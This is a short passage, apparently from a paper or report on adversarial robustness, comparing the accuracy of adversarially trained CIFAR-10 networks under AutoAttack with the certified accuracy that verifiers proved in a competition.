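The difference is largest between the best networks of each kind. At a radius of 8 grey levels on CIFAR-10, the leading adversarially trained networks keep more than 70% accuracy under AutoAttack, about twice the best certified accuracy in the table. Those networks may be nearly as robust as the attacks suggest, but they are much larger than the certified ones, and no verifier in the competition proved an accuracy close to 70% at that radius.
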